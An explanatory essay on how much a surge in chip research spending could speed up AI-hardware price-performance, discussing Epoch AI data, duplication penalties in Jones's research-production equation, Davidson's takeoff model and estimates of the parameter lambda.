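# How far a surge in chip research spending can speed up computing price-performance: duplication penalties and lead times

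## How does spending on chip research make computing cheaper?

Price-performance is the amount of computation a buyer gets per inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware. Engineers usually measure it in FLOP per dollar, where a FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. Price-performance has risen for decades, largely because chip companies pay engineers to find designs, manufacturing methods and machines that provide more computation for the same money. Those companies now have much more to spend because AI developers want more advanced chips than the industry can supply.

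If the chip industry doubled its research budgets this year, buyers of AI chips would notice almost nothing at first. Over the following years, chips would improve faster than they otherwise would have, though by less than the doubled budget might suggest. The size and timing of the speedup depend on where the money goes and what obstacles the research faces.

### What a dollar of AI chips buys

A chip's price is a poor guide to the price of computation. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, launched its flagship P100 in 2016 at $5,700 and its H100 in 2022 at $34,000. Yet the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Since it cost six times as much, each H100 performs about a hundred times as much computation as a P100.

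The best measure for recent years comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and its hardware. It estimates that between early 2023 and late 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI multiplied the number of each of 24 chip models sold by that model's peak performance, then divided the total by what buyers spent in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sold more count for more. It defines performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so switching to shorter, less precise numbers raises a chip's score little. Epoch AI then fitted an exponential curve to the twelve quarterly figures to estimate the annual growth rate, which has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

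Nearly all of that growth came in one step. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's, took over the market. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for 79% of the roughly $60 billion that buyers spent. From the first quarter of the series to the last, eleven quarters later, price-performance rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or about 40% a year. The fitted curve gives a higher rate because the series is fairly flat at both ends and climbs in the middle. Three years of data with only one change of chip generation are weak evidence for a trend.

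Older growth models assume a slower baseline of roughly 28% a year, the rate at which price-performance grew among GPUs (graphics processing units, from which most AI chips descend) released between 2006 and 2022. Epoch AI gives a similar long-run pace, with price-performance doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. That is 28% a year as a continuous rate, or 32% compounded annually.

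Most of the jump from 28% to 49% probably didn't come from the AI boom's research money. The older series counts each GPU model once, at its launch price, includes many gaming cards, and measures ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The newer one covers only AI chips, weights them by sales, and measures the arithmetic that AI programs use. AI chips had been improving quickly on that kind of arithmetic long before 2023. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016, which over nine years also comes to about 49% a year. Even that comparison somewhat overstates the trend, because the P100 came just before Nvidia added circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, which was a one-time gain.

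Any forecast depends a good deal on the baseline growth rate. Over ten years, price-performance increases 16-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years and 54-fold if it grows 49% a year.

Research mostly affects the cost of producing chips, but buyers pay a price that also includes the seller's margin. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter to July 2026. Chips and systems that sold for $96.2 billion had cost it $24.1 billion. Research can make computation cheaper to produce without buyers seeing the saving, and buyers can get a better deal without any research. In Epoch AI's data, the H100 delivered a quarter more performance per dollar in late 2025 than in early 2023, although the chip had not changed. Its estimated price had fallen from $30,000 to $26,000, and inflation accounted for the rest of the gain. Google's TPU v6e, which Google designs for its own data centres, delivers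 about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which doesn't include a margin as large as Nvidia's.

### The layers of chip research

More than one company does the research behind an AI chip. The work falls into layers, each of which lowers the cost of computation in a different way.

Designers decide what circuits go on a chip and how data moves between them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips, and most of them own no chip factories. Better design gets more useful arithmetic from the same number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, chiefly by fitting the circuits to the few operations that AI programs repeat. Shorter number formats have also helped, because halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI notes that little of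 this gain remains, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

The manufacturing process is the series of steps used to print those circuits on silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, develops a new generation of the process, called a process node, every few years. Its 2-nanometre node, N2, entered volume production at the end of 2025. Node names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. A new node packs transistors more densely and cuts the energy each one uses. Process researchers also work to raise yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that are usable, which directly lowers the cost per usable chip.

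For decades, denser nodes also made transistors cheaper, producing the long exponential fall in cost per transistor known as Moore's law. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that the cost per transistor began to level off around 2012, though the chart behind this claim ends in 2016. The same chapter concludes that specialised hardware is now the only known way to keep raising performance per dollar and per watt. TSMC, however, promises that its own A14 process, the next full node after N2, will improve cost as well as speed, power and density. Either way, buyers can no longer count on a new node alone to make computing cheaper, and improvements depend more on chip design than they used to.

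Each node also costs more to develop than the last. Hutcheson (2025) estimates in *The R&D Crisis redux* that the cost of the research needed to reach the first tape-out, when a finished chip design is sent for manufacture, rises by close to 30% per node. If that continues, the coming 7-angstrom node will cost just under $10 billion in process research. Part of any increase in process budgets is therefore needed just to keep developing nodes at the same pace.

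TSMC in turn depends on equipment and materials. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most complex machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. *Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report, lists work on faster versions of its current machines, a newer line of systems for future nodes, and tools that inspect wafers for defects. A faster machine processes more wafers, so each wafer costs less. Makers of silicon wafers, chemicals and light-sensitive materials also do research, often with TSMC's engineers.

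Price-performance also depends on memory and packaging. An AI chip sits idle unless data reaches it fast enough, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, which is the most expensive component of the finished product. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one package and pays for much of the packaging research itself. Memory holds back price-performance. According to the Stanford chapter, its cost per bit has improved only modestly because the newer three-dimensional structures cost more to make.

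### Who pays, and for what

Research spending pays for new knowledge, such as a new circuit, manufacturing recipe or machine. Capital spending pays for factories and their equipment, which use existing knowledge to make more chips. A second factory running the same process doubles output but does not improve each chip's performance. It may lower prices by easing a shortage, but this way of making computing cheaper has different limits from research.

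On its *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, TSMC reported capital spending of US$40.9 billion for 2025, about five times its research budget. The other two companies spend more on research than on capital.

| Company | Layer | Year | Research spending | Change on previous year | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Design | To January 2026 | $18.5 billion | +43% | $6.0 billion |
| TSMC | Process and packaging | 2025 | NT$246 billion (about US$7.9 billion) | +21% | US$40.9 billion |
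| ASML | Equipment | 2025 | €4.7 billion | +9% | €1.6 billion |

Together the three companies spent a little over $30 billion on research. The industry's total is much larger, since that figure leaves out the three memory makers, Intel, AMD, the chip teams at Google and Amazon, and every other equipment supplier. But not all of the $30 billion went into AI chips. Nvidia's figure includes software, AI models, robotics and self-driving cars, and TSMC also develops processes for phones, cameras and car electronics.

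Nvidia has already doubled its research budget. It spent $7.05 billion on research in the quarter to July 2026, 64% more than a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $28 billion, more than twice what it spent in the year to January 2025. In November it reported that its operating expenses, most of which are research, had again grown by more than half in a year. Research budgets have grown much more slowly at TSMC, and more slowly still at ASML. So far, most of the surge at these three companies has therefore gone into chip design.

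Company accounts don't cleanly separate research spending from capital spending. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia paid $13 billion to Groq, a smaller chip company whose technology it licensed. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) lists the payment under investments rather than research, although it bought access to work that Groq's engineers had already done. Capital spending can also fund research indirectly. When TSMC buys a machine from ASML, the purchase is capital spending for TSMC and revenue for ASML, which spends about 14% of its sales on research. A boom in factory building therefore pays for some equipment research, even if nobody intends it to.

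### Why doubled budgets do not double progress

Duplication is one obstacle. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design chips for much the same arithmetic, and they keep their work secret from one another. If each doubled its number of engineers, many of the new teams would look for the same improvements and sometimes find the same ones. Growth models represent this loss with a single number, the duplication parameter. Hutcheson recalls that some twenty years ago, research spending was growing at 12% a year and chip sales at 6%, and companies coped by collaborating and merging, so fewer of them paid for the same work. He sees little left to merge today, with TSMC nearly alone at the leading edge of processor manufacturing. If he is right, overlap between rival companies is now a bigger problem in design than in process research, though teams inside one company can still hinder each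 other.

Buyers would notice the delay most. TSMC was already developing A14 in 2025 and plans volume production for 2028, so money that arrives now helps A14 less than the nodes after it, which are still at the exploratory stage. New chip designs reach customers sooner than new nodes, but they also need time to take over the market. Blackwell chips first appear in Epoch AI's sales data in the last quarter of 2024, with a fifth of that quarter's spending, and did not pass half until two quarters later, long after the research behind them was finished.

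Experienced chip engineers are scarce, so a company that cannot find more of them ends up paying more for the ones it has. Private companies in Taiwan spent NT$981 billion on research of every kind in 2025 (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan's R&D investment reaches NT$1.13 trillion in 2025*), and TSMC's research budget equals a quarter of that sum. To double its real research effort at home, TSMC would have to find people and laboratories equal to another quarter of the research that Taiwan's private sector now does. Chuang also cites academics who consider the island's locally trained doctoral students generally weaker at research.

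## What is the duplication penalty, and why does it matter most in a surge?

The duplication penalty is the progress that research loses when more people and money go into the same field in the same year. Economists usually express it with an equation from *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). Jones proposed the equation to correct earlier growth models, which implied that an economy with more researchers should keep growing faster. He argued that the history of the industrialised countries contradicts those models. Economists have since applied his equation to single technologies, including computing hardware.

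### The equation, term by term

For chips, the equation is

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^φ

A is price-performance, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. R is real research input, the year's research spending adjusted for general inflation and for rises in researchers' pay and equipment prices. Theta (θ) is a constant that converts research into progress. Most disagreement about research concerns the two exponents.

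If research input is multiplied by m, that year's progress is multiplied by m^λ, where lambda (λ) is the duplication parameter. If lambda is 1, doubling research doubles progress. If it is below 1, each addition to research adds less progress than the one before, so a smaller lambda means a larger penalty. This can confuse readers of the Full Takeoff Model, Tom Davidson's 2023 growth model of AI progress, because it labels the exponent itself the "parallelization penalty". In that model, a "penalty" of 0.7 is milder than one of 0.4.

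| Lambda | Yearly progress if research doubles | Yearly progress if research rises tenfold | Research needed to double yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 1.32 | × 2.5 | × 5.7 |
| 0.7 | × 1.62 | × 5.0 | × 2.7 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 10 | × 2 |

In an ordinary year, the choice of lambda hardly matters. If research grows by 5%, yearly progress rises by 2% with a lambda of 0.4 and by 5% with a lambda of 1. If research grows tenfold, the two forecasts differ by a factor of four.

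Phi (φ), the fishing-out parameter, describes how past progress changes the difficulty of further progress. If phi is 0, a given amount of research always adds the same amount of computation per dollar, which is a shrinking percentage gain as chips improve. If phi is 1, the same research always produces the same percentage growth. Between 0 and 1, price-performance can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if research keeps growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that phi is below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

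The two exponents describe different losses, duplication and fishing out. If ten teams find the same circuit improvement this year, nine of them have duplicated work, and the loss would disappear if those nine stopped. Fishing out happens when one team finds the improvement and only harder ones remain for next year. Cutting the budget would not reverse that loss, because the easy improvement has already been made.

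### Adding up years of research

The equation gives progress at one moment. To find what many years of research add up to, move the terms in A to one side:

A^(−φ) dA = θ × R^λ dt

For any phi below 1, integrating both sides gives

A^(1−φ) = (1−φ) × θ × S + a constant

where S is the sum over time of R^λ, or cumulative effective research input. If S includes research from far enough back, the constant is negligible and A is proportional to S^r, where r = 1/(1−φ). Each doubling of S therefore produces r doublings of price-performance.

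Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates that r is 5.2 for graphics processors. At that value, doubling cumulative research makes computing 37 times cheaper. Each doubling of price-performance needs about 14% more effective research than the last, since 2^(1/5.2) is 1.14.

How far back the starting date needs to be depends on the exponent 1−φ. With an r of 5.2, this exponent is only 0.19, so the starting level of price-performance fades from the sum very slowly. Even after a thousandfold improvement, the starting term is still about a quarter of the current one. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that a good starting date is hard to choose because the researcher is still trying to estimate the exponent.

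### What lambda bundles together

Lambda is a single number for several kinds of loss, and they do not all behave like a constant exponent.

Independent teams can find the same thing. Suppose chip design has a hundred open problems, and each team picks one at random, without knowing the others' choices, and solves it within the year. Fifty teams would solve about 40 different problems, a hundred teams 63, two hundred teams 87 and four hundred teams 98. The first doubling corresponds to a lambda of 0.68, the second to 0.45 and the third to 0.18. Even in this simple case, lambda falls as the field gets more crowded.

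Research teams crowd into the problems with the largest rewards rather than picking at random. When the first company to patent or ship an invention takes most of the profit, several companies will knowingly race for it. The loss from duplication therefore depends on who gets the money, and is probably larger among competing chip designers than at TSMC.

Overlapping work can still be useful, because research often fails. If two teams each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, so the second team adds 25 percentage points, half as much as the first.

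Coordination takes time as well. Ten engineers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and twenty form 190. Managers can limit the need to talk by dividing a chip into blocks that separate groups design, so coordination time grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. Some of that time is temporary, since newcomers eventually learn the work and stop taking up their colleagues' time.

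A company with a fixed budget funds its most promising projects first, so extra money goes to weaker projects and possibly to weaker researchers. Economists often convert research spending into real input by dividing it by researchers' wages, but as Erdil and colleagues note, this correction may not account for the possibility that the next hire is less productive than the average current researcher.

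Some steps have to happen in order, because engineers must see how one test wafer turned out before they know what to change on the next. A bigger budget lets them try more variants in each round, but they still have to wait for the results before starting another. An exponent represents this limit badly because R^λ has no ceiling. With a lambda of 0.7, a thousandfold increase in research would produce 126 times as much progress in the same year, which is absurd if each round of testing takes months.

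A constant exponent is a reasonable summary of duplicated discoveries, races, weaker projects and the lasting part of coordination overhead, at least over a moderate range of budgets. Higher pay belongs in the calculation of R, and waiting for results belongs in the lead time. How quickly each researcher works through successive steps is a separate matter. Keeping these effects apart avoids counting a loss twice. For example, a low lambda estimated from raw spending may partly reflect rising salaries, so also deducting salary growth from the budget would exaggerate the penalty.

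Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities instead of assuming constant exponents. An elasticity is the percentage change in progress for a 1% change in research, measured at the current level of each. This approach fits the example of the hundred problems better, but an elasticity measured at today's budget is a poor guide to what would happen at ten times that budget.

### Should a sudden rise carry a lower lambda?

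Jones's equation doesn't account for how quickly research effort reaches a given level. In the equation, an effort that grew tenfold overnight makes as much progress that year as one that took thirty years to grow tenfold, provided chips are equally advanced in both cases.

That is hard to believe. During a slow expansion, solving problems reveals new ones, and universities train more engineers. If the hundred open problems and the number of teams both doubled, the teams would solve twice as many problems, and anyone measuring lambda from the totals would get 1. But if the number of teams doubled suddenly, they would all be working on the same hundred problems.

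Davidson's example of a very fast expansion is covid-19 research, where the number of published papers grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. He takes this as a sign that scientists can and will change fields quickly, but doubts that the new authors added nearly as much value as the existing experts. A count of papers or people would therefore overstate how much effective research had grown.

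If chip companies had good projects that they could not afford, however, the first part of a sudden spending increase would fund those, and little would be lost to duplication. Once that backlog is gone, extra teams have to compete for the same problems. A lambda estimated from decades of slow growth is therefore probably too high for a large, sudden increase, but we can't calculate by how much from the equation.

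### Why a smooth history cannot reveal lambda

The obvious way to measure lambda would be to compare past research with past progress. If both have grown steadily, this does not work.

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of price-performance, θ × R^λ × A^(φ−1). For that growth rate to stay constant, rising research must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of progress. In terms of the growth rates of research (g_R) and price-performance (g_A), this means that λ × g_R = (1−φ) × g_A, or

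g_A = λ × g_R / (1−φ)

Both growth rates are observable, but together they determine only the ratio λ/(1−φ). If companies steadily needed more research to keep chips improving at the same pace, the cause could have been researchers duplicating one another's work, problems getting harder, or any mixture of the two.

The notation makes this easier to miss, because Erdil and colleagues use r for λ/(1−φ), while Davidson uses it for 1/(1−φ). The two are equal only when λ is 1.

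Davidson's estimate uses growth rates from 2006 to 2022, when the price-performance of graphics processors grew 28% a year and cumulative research spending grew 5.4% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 5.2. Because he didn't discount the spending for duplication, 5.2 is the value of r only if lambda is 1. With a lower lambda, a higher r would fit the same growth rates equally well.

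The table below compares three models that fit this history. In each one, research suddenly doubles and then keeps growing at 5.4% a year from its new level. The figures ignore lead times, so real progress would come later.

| Lambda | r that fits the history | Growth in price-performance before the surge | Growth just after research doubles | Years for S to make half of its eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
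| 1 | 5.2 | 28% | 56% | 13 |
| 0.7 | 7.4 | 28% | 45% | 18 |
| 0.4 | 13 | 28% | 37% | 32 |

The last column compares S with the level it would have reached without the surge. S gradually approaches 2^λ times that level, and does so more slowly when λ is lower.

The three models give the same results for the past and for the very long run, when price-performance is 2^(λr) times as high as it would have been without the surge. That is 2^5.2, or 37 times, in every row. The 37 is not a literal forecast, because r must eventually fall as chips approach physical limits, as it does in the Full Takeoff Model. But the models differ sharply in how soon the gains come, so a forecast for the five or ten years after a surge depends heavily on lambda, while one for the end of the century depends mostly on the ratio.

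The same is true if research starts to grow faster instead of jumping to a new level. Davidson guesses that once companies and governments recognise how much advanced AI could be worth, real research input might grow 17% a year. Multiplying by 5.2 gives an eventual growth rate of 88% a year for price-performance, whatever lambda is, provided that r fits the history. He calculates that reaching that rate would take more than ten years, because the new research is small at first compared with all the research before it. A larger duplication penalty makes the delay longer.

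Davidson worries that his model is too conservative because it assumes spending responds to AI only by growing faster, with no one-time jump. So far the industry has seen some of both, as spending rose in something close to a jump at Nvidia and grew more slowly at ASML.

### What a break in the trend could show

To separate lambda from phi, researchers need data from a period when research growth changed. Erdil and colleagues show that they also need at least four measurements of price-performance, because the equation has three unknowns (lambda, phi and theta), and more than four if the measurements contain random error.

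Davidson's longer data series does contain a break, but it has only three measurements of price-performance, for 1970, 2008 and 2018. Cumulative research grew 8.5% a year before 2008 and 5.4% a year afterwards, while price-performance growth fell from 61% to 23%. If the ratio between the two growth rates had stayed the same, slower research growth would have reduced price-performance growth only to about 39%. The rest of the fall could come from worsening returns or from errors in the data, but three measurements are too few to tell which.

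Dividing growth rates is less reliable when the trend is unsteady, particularly if lambda is small. Erdil and colleagues show that the method still works reasonably well if research keeps rising and lambda is large. When lambda is small, cumulative effective input, S, barely responds to recent changes in spending. Current progress then reflects decades of past research, so comparing it with current research growth is misleading. If lambda is zero, S rises by the same amount every year no matter what companies spend.

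That extreme case is hard to rule out statistically. Erdil and colleagues report that in many practical cases, no available measure of research input significantly improves the equation's fit over a lambda of zero. Sparse, noisy data are a better explanation for this than research spending having no effect on progress.

### How a lower lambda can distort the baseline

Forecasters who add a duplication penalty to an existing model without refitting r will underestimate steady growth. For example, if they keep Davidson's r of 5.2 but lower lambda from 1 to 0.7, predicted growth in price-performance falls to 0.7 × 5.2 × 5.4%, or 20% a year, although the historical figure is 28%. With a lambda of 0.4, it falls to 11%. Over ten years without a surge, the predicted improvement shrinks from 16-fold to 7-fold with a lambda of 0.7, or 3-fold with a lambda of 0.4.

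The mistake is clearest at the start of the surge. With a lambda of 0.4 and r left at 5.2, doubling research raises growth from 11% to 15% a year, about half the rate the industry had already achieved without a surge. With r refitted to 13, growth rises from 28% to 37%. The doubling multiplies growth by 1.32 in both cases, but the uncorrected model starts from a growth rate far below the industry's actual one.

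Davidson notes that estimates of r need an adjustment for duplication, which he discusses in an appendix. Anyone who uses the 5.2 from his main text with the lambda from his model needs to make that adjustment.

### The value Davidson chose

Davidson's best guess for lambda is about two-thirds, and the Full Takeoff Model uses 0.7. The difference is too small to matter. Doubling research multiplies yearly progress by 1.59 if lambda is two-thirds and by 1.62 if it is 0.7. A tenfold increase multiplies it by 4.6 or 5.0, respectively.

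Other assumptions can change the model's results a great deal even when lambda stays the same. In a discussion of Davidson's report, Kannegieter compares two sets of assumptions, both with lambda at 0.7. The model reaches full automation in 2027 with the aggressive settings and in 2040 with the best-guess settings.

The forecast also depends on what counts as chip research, because lambda applies to the proportional increase in research. Davidson starts from about $80 billion a year, roughly what the whole semiconductor industry spent on research in 2022. An extra $20 billion would increase that by a quarter, which would raise yearly progress by 17% with a lambda of 0.7. If only research on AI chips counts, and the starting figure is $5 billion, the same $20 billion would multiply research by five and yearly progress by about three.

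Davidson thinks the narrower measure is more relevant in the short term, when companies can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. Over longer periods, progress may need entirely new kinds of hardware, which makes the broader measure more relevant. He concludes that his model may underestimate hardware progress in the short term and overestimate it in the long term. Changing the measure also changes the model's fit to historical data. Erdil and colleagues explain that research in a new, narrow field often grows much faster than research in the broad field around it, because it starts from a smaller base. With the narrower measure, the same record of progress then implies lower returns to research.

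Davidson describes his figures for research growth and returns as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". His lambda deserves no more confidence than those figures. He also leaves open how sharply returns would diminish if spending on hardware research rose within a single year.

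## How large is the penalty, by the evidence?

Nobody appears to have measured lambda for chip research specifically. Economists have estimated it for whole economies and for a few kinds of software, with results ranging from nearly zero to more than 2. Some of that spread reflects differences between the fields, but most of it probably comes from the difficulty of measuring lambda.

### The average across many studies

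Sequeira and Neves (2020) collected existing estimates of how strongly new knowledge responds to research resources in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*. The estimates average about 0.2. At that value, doubling research adds only 15% to a year's progress, and doubling progress takes 32 times as much research.

The two economists treated each estimate as a data point and looked for features of the original studies that correlated with higher or lower values. Some of the patterns suggest that 0.2 is too low for real research input.

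Studies that measure research by labour tend to get higher values, which makes sense if spending figures include pay rises. Estimates are also higher when studies use instrumental variables, a technique that looks only at changes in research caused by some outside factor. One benefit is that it can remove the effect of random errors in the data. If half the variation in a study's research figures is random error, a simple regression gives only about half the true effect.

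International comparisons can also easily misjudge how much a country's own research contributes if they ignore its researchers' use of discoveries from other countries. Sequeira and Neves find higher values when studies include variables for international links, and lower values when studies cover only rich countries.

Delays can also look like duplication. Suppose a government doubles research funding and the results arrive eight years later. An economist who compares funding with results over the first five years will conclude that the money achieved almost nothing. Anyone forecasting chip progress who takes lambda from such a study and adds a lead time counts the delay twice.

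However, Sequeira and Neves report some evidence of publication bias, which usually inflates an average because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. The true value could therefore be below 0.2.

Growth modellers have tended to assume values of lambda higher than 0.2 without estimating them. Charles Jones and John Williams did so in a 2000 model of whether economies invest too much or too little in research. Sequeira and Neves point out that this model can produce overinvestment even with a lambda above their own average, provided existing knowledge helps new research a great deal. In that case governments should tax research, but most subsidise it, so either most countries have the wrong research policy or 0.2 is too low.

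### Estimates from single fields

Erdil and colleagues fitted versions of Jones's equation to the history of the American economy and of five kinds of software. The table gives their results for lambda.

| Field | Period | Measure of research | Lambda | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 1948–2014 | Spending divided by graduate wages | 1.33 | Standard error 0.82 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 2013–2024 | Tests run per day | 0.39 | Standard error 0.08 |
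| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 |

The American series is almost useless for estimating lambda, even though its 67 years of data make it look like the best of these. Research and productivity rose together so closely that their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the series is worth only about three independent observations for separating lambda from the growing difficulty of research. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, lambda came out negative in six, which would mean that more research slows progress. A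 lambda of zero also fits the data acceptably.

The last four rows contain even less information. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for how fast software improved over the whole period. They started from a deliberately vague assumption, with a median lambda of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7, and updated it on that figure. The ranges narrowed, but all four still include values well below 0.7 and well above 1, so the medians above 1 are no reason to think that research becomes more productive as it gets more crowded.

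Stockfish is the most informative case. Its developers propose small changes to the program, and volunteers' computers play thousands of games to test whether each change makes it stronger. The number of tests per day varied in ways that did not simply track the program's progress, so Erdil and colleagues could separate the two exponents. They converted 255 measurements of playing strength into how much less computing a newer version needs to play equally well. The fitted lambda of 0.39 means doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%.

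This value is low for a project with so little of the usual duplication. Stockfish is open-source, so its developers can see one another's work, and companies aren't racing each other for patents. Higher salaries can't explain the result either, because research is measured by the number of tests. One possible reason is that developers test their best ideas first, so extra tests go to weaker ones.

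But tests are only one of the things that improve a chess program. If volunteers donate twice as many computers while the number of programmers stays the same, progress should rise by less than if both had doubled, so 0.39 may be too low for an industry that expands everything at once. People may also run more tests when they expect quick gains, which would make testing look more productive than it is. Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this. They say the evidence that testing affects progress at all is statistically significant but weaker than they would like.

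### What the history of chips allows

For chips themselves, the best-known evidence is about the overall productivity of research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Output per researcher therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. They adjusted research spending for the wages of highly educated workers.

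Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. This implicitly assumes a lambda of 1, so all of the 18-fold fall counts as problems getting harder. If lambda is lower, some of the fall comes from crowding.

| Lambda | Fall in output per researcher from crowding | Fall from harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 18-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.4-fold | 7.6-fold |
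| 0.4 | 5.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.2 | 10-fold | 1.8-fold |

The two effects multiply to 18 in each row. The history fits all four rows equally well, but the last one is hard to believe. It implies that raising chip density by a given percentage became less than twice as hard over some four decades, while density rose about a million-fold. Hutcheson estimates that process research costs close to 30% more with each node, which more than doubles the cost in three nodes and suggests that difficulty rose much faster than the last row implies. Some of the cost increase is higher pay, and some may come from crowding inside the companies, but rivals repeating one another's work cannot explain why a single company's programme keeps getting more expensive.

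This argument makes a lambda as low as 0.2 unlikely for manufacturing research, but it is consistent with both 0.4 and 0.7. It also depends on counting the right researchers. Erdil and colleagues cite critics who argue that other reasonable counts would considerably change the findings about Moore's law.

### Paying to finish sooner

A surge differs from decades of steady growth, so the most relevant evidence would come from companies that tried to hurry. From the 1960s onwards, the American economist Edwin Mansfield asked companies how the cost of particular innovations would have changed if they had worked faster or slower, and found that finishing sooner would generally have cost more.

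Measurements of this kind imply a value for lambda. Suppose a company needs a fixed amount of effective research for a project. If it spends at rate R for time T, then R^λ × T stays the same however fast it works. To halve T, the company must raise R by a factor of 2^(1/λ). It pays that rate for only half as long, so the total cost rises by a factor of 2^(1/λ − 1). With a lambda of 0.7, finishing in half the time costs 35% more. With 0.4 it costs 2.8 times as much, and with 0.2 it costs 16 times as much.

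For small changes, if finishing 1% sooner adds e% to the total cost, lambda is 1/(1 + e). A company that pays 1% more to save 1% of the time has a lambda of 0.5, and one that pays 2% more for the same saving has a lambda of a third.

Such a figure applies to one project, while a surge affects a whole industry. Doubling the team on a project that is mostly waiting for test wafers may achieve little, but the added engineers could have started another project that year, so the figure may overstate the industry's penalty. It may also understate the penalty, because cost-and-time studies don't count work that rival companies duplicate.

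### Counting discoveries that several teams make

Rival teams sometimes invent the same thing. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor independently invented the integrated circuit, the basis of modern chips, within months of each other in 1958 and 1959.

The earlier example of a hundred teams choosing at random among a hundred open problems shows how to turn such cases into a lambda. The teams solve about 63 of the problems, and 37 of those have only one solver. Removing a team loses a discovery only if that team was the sole solver, so the average loss is 0.37 discoveries, while the average team accounts for 0.63. A 1% change in the number of teams therefore changes the number of discoveries by about 0.58% (0.37/0.63), compared with 1% if there were no duplication, which means a local lambda of 0.58.

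When teams are equally able and each solves one problem, lambda is the share of discoveries that only one team makes. If 30% of discoveries in chip design were made by more than one team, lambda would be 0.7.

Nobody can look this share up. Histories of invention record famous double discoveries but leave out the thousands of single ones. Companies also keep much of their work secret and may abandon a project once a rival announces the result. As a result, much duplication leaves no public trace.

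Extra teams can speed up progress even when they all compete for the same prize. In the simplest economic models of patent races, each team has the same chance of success every month, no matter how long it has been working. With two teams, the discovery comes in half the time on average. Progress is therefore twice as fast, which means a lambda of 1, even though the losing team gets nothing. If the work is instead a known list of steps that takes every team two years, a second team saves no time and lambda is zero.

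Chip research has some of both. Looking for a new transistor material is more like the lottery, since no one knows which candidate will work. Getting a chosen process ready for production is more like the list of steps. Extra money therefore probably funds less duplicate work in exploratory research, although that research takes longest to reach buyers.

### Is the chip industry unusually wasteful?

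The industry seems to duplicate a great deal of research. Samsung, Intel and Rapidus, a newer Japanese company, have all been developing processes of roughly the same generation as TSMC's N2. If three manufacturers each spend the nearly $10 billion that Hutcheson expects for the 7-angstrom node, they will together pay nearly $30 billion to learn many of the same things.

That would be expensive, but it wouldn't show that lambda is low. Suppose two-thirds of the $30 billion repeats work done elsewhere. If all three companies double their budgets and still repeat two-thirds, original research doubles too. A constant share of duplicated work lowers theta in Jones's equation, while lambda is lower only if that share grows with the budget.

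The effect of a surge therefore depends on who receives the money. If TSMC expands its existing programme, it can assign the new engineers to questions no one in the company is studying, whereas a fourth leading-edge manufacturer would have to spend years relearning what the other three already know. China's chip industry has to do the same because export controls prevent it from buying ASML's most advanced machines. Its research may make computing cheaper for Chinese buyers, but much of it repeats work companies elsewhere finished years ago.

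This problem is much smaller for equipment makers. ASML develops each extreme ultraviolet machine once and sells it to every manufacturer that is allowed to buy it, so TSMC, Samsung and Intel don't each pay for a separate programme. A large increase in ASML's research budget could still create coordination problems or fund weaker projects, but no direct rival would be doing the same work on those machines.

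Manufacturers also pool some of their research. In 1987 American chip companies and the federal government set up SEMATECH, a consortium for research on manufacturing methods. At imec, a research centre in Belgium, competing chipmakers work with their suppliers on technologies years from production. Members share the cost of early research and then develop their own production processes. Pooling should raise lambda in the early stages, because one organisation can see what its members are trying and steer new money elsewhere. It doesn't raise lambda in the final stages, where most companies keep their results to themselves.

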